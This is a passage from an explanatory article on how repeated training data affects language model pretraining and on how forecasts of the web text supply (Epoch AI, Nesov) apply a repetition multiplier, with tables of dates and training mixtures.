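*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the earlier paper, extrapolates the fitted law to 5 trillion unique tokens and 10^29 operations. At that scale, the law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla law. The largest dataset used to fit it had 400 million tokens, 12,500 times fewer, and the largest test used a billionth of the compute. Even in this extrapolation, each model trains for only several epochs.

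### Models that tolerate hundreds of epochs

Diffusion language models tolerate far more repetition than standard models, which predict the next token. A diffusion model usually learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, so the same passage gives it a different task in each epoch. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that diffusion models overtook standard ones on a fixed dataset, but only after many more epochs and much more compute.

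*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits a law for when diffusion models begin to overfit. The law predicts that a 10-billion-parameter model could read 1 trillion unique tokens about 1,100 times before its loss began to rise, which would take about 1,100 times the compute of a single pass. That figure marks only where improvement ends, so it is not a multiplier. Diffusion models are also less efficient than standard models when text is plentiful. Ni and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, the best diffusion model trains on two to five times as much text as the best standard model.

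Much of the advantage reported for diffusion models seems to come from comparing them with poorly regularized standard models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay and 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the standard model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two were about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that standard models can match it with dropout and weight decay.

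Hiding tokens can help standard models too. Xu and colleagues trained them on both intact and partly hidden text, on top of strong weight decay, and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The method requires processing each batch twice.

### How the repeats are arranged

Most of these experiments repeated a whole dataset evenly. Repeating a small part of it many times can be much worse. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90 per cent appeared once. The other 10 per cent consisted of repeated copies of a small subset. When that subset was 0.1 per cent of the data and appeared 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as a model half its size.

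The repeated text did more harm than leaving it out would have. According to the Chinchilla formula, removing 10 per cent of the tokens would raise the loss by about 0.01, while halving the model's size would raise it by about 0.10. The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. Repeating a larger subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny one very many times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the intermediate range the model can memorize the subset, but only by using a large share of its capacity.

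They also extrapolated that even two repeats could noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That prediction is for training on 100 billion tokens, which is less than one token per parameter at that size, and they expected less damage in longer runs.

Chai and Xiong found a milder version of the same effect. They compared two ways of repeating data, keeping the number of unique tokens and the number of repeats the same. Showing a smaller subset of the data four times gave a loss 0.004 bits per byte higher than showing a larger subset twice.

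The order of the repeats mattered far more. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the dataset several times in a row before moving on, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a large increase for models whose loss is around 1. Shuffling the portions within each epoch changed loss by less than 0.01.

The multiplier also depends on the type of text. In separate runs on seven sources, loss improved on every source through at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Code is more predictable, and Chai and Xiong found that heavy repetition generally did more harm on more predictable sources. A single multiplier for a mixed web dataset therefore averages over sources that lose value at different rates when repeated.

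### Repetition already in the web

Web text also contains repetition. Developers routinely remove exact and near-exact copies, but translations and paraphrases remain. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that these act more like copies as models improve. They compared the parameter adjustments that a document and its translation produce during training. In weaker models, the two adjustments were often no more alike than those from unrelated documents, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike, so the translation taught those models less that was new.

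Larger collections also contain more near-duplicates than one would expect from smaller ones. Kazdan and colleagues represented 192 million web documents, already stripped of copies, as points, with similar meanings close together. In samples of up to about a million documents, the distance from a document to its nearest neighbor shrank at a steady rate as the sample grew. Beyond 10 million documents, it shrank much faster.

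Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test the effect of paraphrases and translations directly, so they estimated it by training models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on a limited pool of documents with exact repeats. The repeats barely raised the loss of small models, but the increase grew quickly with model size. Exact repeats are a worst case, so paraphrases and translations should do less harm.

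If near-duplicates act as repeats for a large model, its first pass over the web already includes some repetition, and the web contains less distinct text than its token count implies. This could raise or lower the multiplier, because the larger fresh dataset used for comparison would contain near-duplicates too.

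## How do estimates of the text supply use the multiplier?

Forecasters usually start with an estimate of all the text on the web, subtract the text not worth training on, and multiply the rest by a repetition factor. They then work out when training datasets will reach that size. In Epoch AI's forecast, the factor is about 4, which delays that date by roughly a year and a half.

### From the raw stock to the effective stock

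The 2024 version of the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues starts with Google's index, which they estimate at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes, so these central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. After simulating the uncertainty in each input, they estimate the raw stock at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

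Much of this text is too poor to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. The 10 per cent figure comes from an experiment in which standard filters kept a fifth of the raw data and the best model trained on half of what remained.

They read the 2023 law as allowing a maximum multiplier of between 3 and 15. Those numbers appear to be the two fitted values of R*, 2.9 and 15.4. If so, both maximums should be one higher. They then cut the top of the range to 5, because a multiplier of 15 would take a very inefficient run with far more epochs than the usual one to four. The 2023 formula supports this reasoning, since it gives about 38 epochs for a multiplier of 15 and between five and six for a multiplier of 5.

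With the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, the calculation is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The two adjustments happen to nearly cancel at the midpoints of their ranges, so the effective stock is not far below the raw one. Keeping 10 per cent of the text and multiplying by 3 would give about 150 trillion tokens, while keeping 40 per cent and multiplying by 5 would give about 1,000 trillion.

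Repetition adds little to the stated uncertainty. If each of the three ranges is a 95 per cent interval and the errors are independent, the size of the web accounts for about 78 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the effective stock, and repetition for about 3 per cent. But the range for repetition is narrow partly because Villalobos and colleagues capped it based on common practice, which could change if text became scarce.

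In a summary of the same work, Epoch AI gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The summary gives the repetition factor as 2 to 5 instead of 3 to 5. Using the geometric mean of 2 and 5, about 3.2, lowers the estimate from 400 trillion to about 320 trillion, which may explain most of the difference between the two figures.

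### Why the 2022 dates moved

In the first version of the forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to exhaust high-quality language text before 2026, with median dates in 2024. The newer forecast's median is 2028.

Epoch AI gives two reasons for the change. The 2022 estimate of 10 trillion high-quality tokens assumed a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and papers. Later research found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The 2023 results on repetition then raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

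Datasets were growing 2.4-fold a year, so a stock five times larger lasts about 1.8 years longer. The repetition factor adds between 0.8 and 1.8 years, which explains a good part of the four-year shift, but probably less than the revised view of web text does.

### What the factor does to the date

A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the date is. Suppose that the largest training dataset held 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024 and that 102 trillion tokens of usable text exist, which is a fifth of 510 trillion. The time until the two meet is

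years = log(102 trillion × multiplier / 10 trillion) / log(annual growth)

The table gives the resulting dates for the central growth rate and for both ends of the 95 per cent interval that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

| Multiplier | Effective stock | 1.9-fold growth a year | 2.4-fold | 3.0-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repetition) | 102 trillion | late 2027 | late 2026 | early 2026 |
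| 3.9 | 398 trillion | late 2029 | early 2028 | spring 2027 |
| 16.4 (2023 ceiling) | 1,673 trillion | early 2032 | end of 2029 | mid-2028 |

If the calculation started in mid-2024, every date would be six months later. At 2.4-fold annual growth, each doubling of the multiplier delays the date by about nine and a half months. A multiplier of 3.9 delays it by 19 months, and even the ceiling delays it by only about three years. For comparison, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding all the non-public text on social media and messaging services would delay the date by about a year and a half.

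The full forecast gives equal weight to the historical growth of datasets and to a projection based on available compute, and its 80 per cent interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Growth in the compute-based projection slows after about 2030, so a large multiplier would add somewhat more time than the table implies.

Overtraining uses up the text sooner. An overtrained model has fewer parameters and more training tokens than would be best for its training compute, which makes it cheaper to run. At fivefold overtraining, a model trains on 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, and for the same compute it needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. That brings forward the date when the text runs out by about 11 months. According to Epoch AI, Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B tenfold. If the largest models were overtrained by the same factor, overtraining would cancel 16 of the 19 months that repetition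 adds.

Disclosed datasets have grown more slowly than the calculation assumes, which implies a dataset of about 105 trillion tokens by September 2026. That month, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) put the training data of recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, at 15 to 40 trillion tokens. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of Microsoft's technical report on its reasoning model of that name, gives a figure of 30 trillion. Held works on Marin, a project that develops language models in the open. Its largest model finished pretraining in November on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

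If the calculation restarts from 40 trillion tokens in September 2026 and datasets still grow 2.4-fold a year, they would reach the limit of the text supply in late 2027 without repetition and in spring 2029 with a multiplier of 3.9. Both dates are about a year later than those in the table. Closed developers may well use larger datasets, and the 2024 forecast already lacked figures for models such as GPT-4, so the disclosed sizes are weak evidence of the size of the largest dataset.

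### Dataset size and tokens processed

Villalobos and colleagues count each token in a dataset once, however often a model trains on it. Yet they compare projected dataset sizes with a stock they have already multiplied to account for repetition. If only 102 trillion usable tokens exist, no developer can assemble a web dataset of 400 trillion. On the central assumptions, the new text runs out in late 2026, and in 2028 a developer would need to train on all of it about four times.

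Repetition also takes extra compute, which a stock measured in effective tokens leaves out. At 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion fresh tokens require 20 trillion parameters and about 5 × 10^28 operations, the figure in the forecast. To get the same effect from 102 trillion tokens, a developer would need 4.2 epochs and about 8 per cent more compute according to the main 2023 formula. With the lower R* of 7.8 from the FineWeb runs, it would take 4.6 epochs and 19 per cent more compute. These corrections are small, but they become large for bigger multipliers. By the 2023 formula, a multiplier of 15 takes two and a half times as much compute as the equivalent fresh text.

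Models could also keep improving after developers had used all the text. Epoch AI estimates that enlarging models on a fixed dataset could improve them as much as up to about 100 times more compute would with plentiful text, after which progress would level off.

### Keeping less text and repeating it more

The forecast treats the share of text kept and the repetition factor separately. In practice, a developer chooses them together, since a stricter filter leaves better text but less of it, and repeating that text can make up the shortfall.

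Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 4.2-billion-parameter models that each processed 84 billion tokens. They started with about 178 billion tokens of C4 and kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. This left 44 billion tokens, which they used for nearly two epochs. The resulting model did better on the 19 language tasks than one trained on 84 billion unfiltered tokens once. They also tried removing passages that overlapped with others, which left 21 billion tokens for four epochs, but this did not help.

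Nesov draws on this experiment in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, suggesting that if crawlers could find 250 trillion tokens, training five times on a selected 50 trillion might be better than training once on all of them. Both runs would use the same compute. By the 2023 formula, five epochs have the effect of 4.5 times as much unique text, so the selected tokens would be equivalent to about 226 trillion fresh ones of the same quality. They would need to be only about 11 per cent more useful per token than the whole collection to match it.

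Nesov calls the evidence from this experiment weak, and it is weaker than the post suggests. The post describes discarding half of a dataset, repeating the other half, and beating the whole, but the filtered text came from a pool twice as large as the unfiltered dataset. The experiment shows that good text read twice can beat average text read once at equal compute. It does not show that the selected quarter of the pool beats a single pass over all 178 billion tokens, which is the comparison that matters to a developer running out of text.

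Villalobos and colleagues similarly observe that, in the experiment behind their 10 per cent figure, using the rest of the data seemed to have no advantage over repeating the best tenth. But selection can leave too little text. *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch*, a small Marin experiment, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 42 billion tokens on text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. About 20 billion tokens of lower-quality text, used 2.1 times, beat 1.26 billion tokens of higher-quality text on every measure. The smaller set would have needed about 33 epochs, so the result reflects extreme repetition more than quality.

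The share of web text that developers can keep also depends on the filter. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) used a language model to extract and select text from a fixed pool of web pages. The method yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used filtering recipe, and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, a more permissive one. Models trained on the new text also predicted better than models trained on either of the others. For a developer who had been using DCLM, that gain in unique text is larger than the gain a few epochs could provide.

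### Repetition in recent training mixtures

Developers also don't apply a single factor to the whole web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to OLMo 2, lists the size of each source before and after mixing. Dividing the size after mixing by the size before gives the average number of times the model trains on each source.

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the mix | Average passes |
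|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21 billion | 51 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

The average for web pages understates how often the model read the pages it was trained on. Only about a third of the web documents went into the mix. If those were of average length, the model read each of them about 1.7 times on average. The developers sorted the pages on each topic by quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best up to seven times, a limit they chose by experiment. In a separate test, they built a 250-billion-token mix from a pool of 1 trillion tokens. Several copies of the best 5 per cent, plus single copies of other good text, worked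 better than one copy of the best quarter.

The Olmo 3 team nevertheless describes the 5.93-trillion-token run as a single epoch, because it counts passes over the finished mix. A reported epoch count can therefore be a poor guide to how many times a model was trained on a given page. The pool held 9.3 trillion tokens, more than the run needed, so the team repeated text by preference rather than out of necessity. Such a mix provides little evidence of how well a model would learn from four passes over the whole web.

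Marin takes a similar approach. Held describes a collection of 25 trillion tokens, or about 23 trillion after deduplication, which the team divided into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team used more than 1,000 small training runs to help decide how often to sample each group. Held considers some documents worth repeating many times, and keeps some poorer text because models will have to handle messy writing in use.

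Small runs can be a misleading guide to choosing a mixture, because the number of repeats depends on the length of the run. A source of 1 billion tokens that makes up 2 per cent of a mix repeats twice in a 100-billion-token run and 20 times in a 1-trillion-token run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) proposes choosing mixtures from small runs that repeat each source as often as the full run will.

Using the same multiplier for all ordinary web text may be less of a problem. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compared several web datasets using 1-billion-parameter models and reports that heavy repetition raised held-out loss by similar amounts on all of them. Chai and Xiong found larger differences between kinds of text, such as code and books.

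### Other forecasts

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, also from 2024, uses a simpler version of the same adjustment. It starts with about 500 trillion tokens for the indexed web, divides by 5 for quality and multiplies by 5 for epochs, which leaves 500 trillion. The largest known dataset has 15 trillion tokens, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the text would run out in about five years.

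The report also works through a deliberately high example that includes images and video. For text alone, it starts with 2,000 trillion tokens, assumes the supply doubles by 2030, discards 80 per cent and trains on the rest for 10 epochs, which comes to 8,000 trillion tokens. Nesov assumes less text but more repetition, with 100 trillion tokens used 20 times. That run would take about 1.6 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times the compute of the original GPT-4. On 2025 chips, it would need about 30 gigawatts of power and cost some $800 billion.

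The last column of the table applies the main 2023 formula to the number of epochs in each forecast.

| Forecast | Text before adjustment | Share kept | Epochs | Factor used | Factor by the 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030, central case | 500 trillion | 20% | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030, high example | 4,000 trillion | 20% | 10 | 10 | 7.8 |
| Nesov, selected text | 250 trillion | 20% | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
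| Nesov, long run | 100 trillion | 100% | 20 | 20 | 11.9 |

These calculations count every epoch as if it were new text. Nesov is mainly counting the tokens a run would process, so multiplying by 20 is correct, but those 2,000 trillion tokens would have the effect of about 1,200 trillion fresh ones. At five epochs the difference is about 10 per cent, which moves the date by less than two months. At 20 epochs it moves the date by about seven months, even before allowing for later evidence that heavy repetition works less well than the 2023 formula predicts. Villalobos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a range for effective data instead of a number of epochs.
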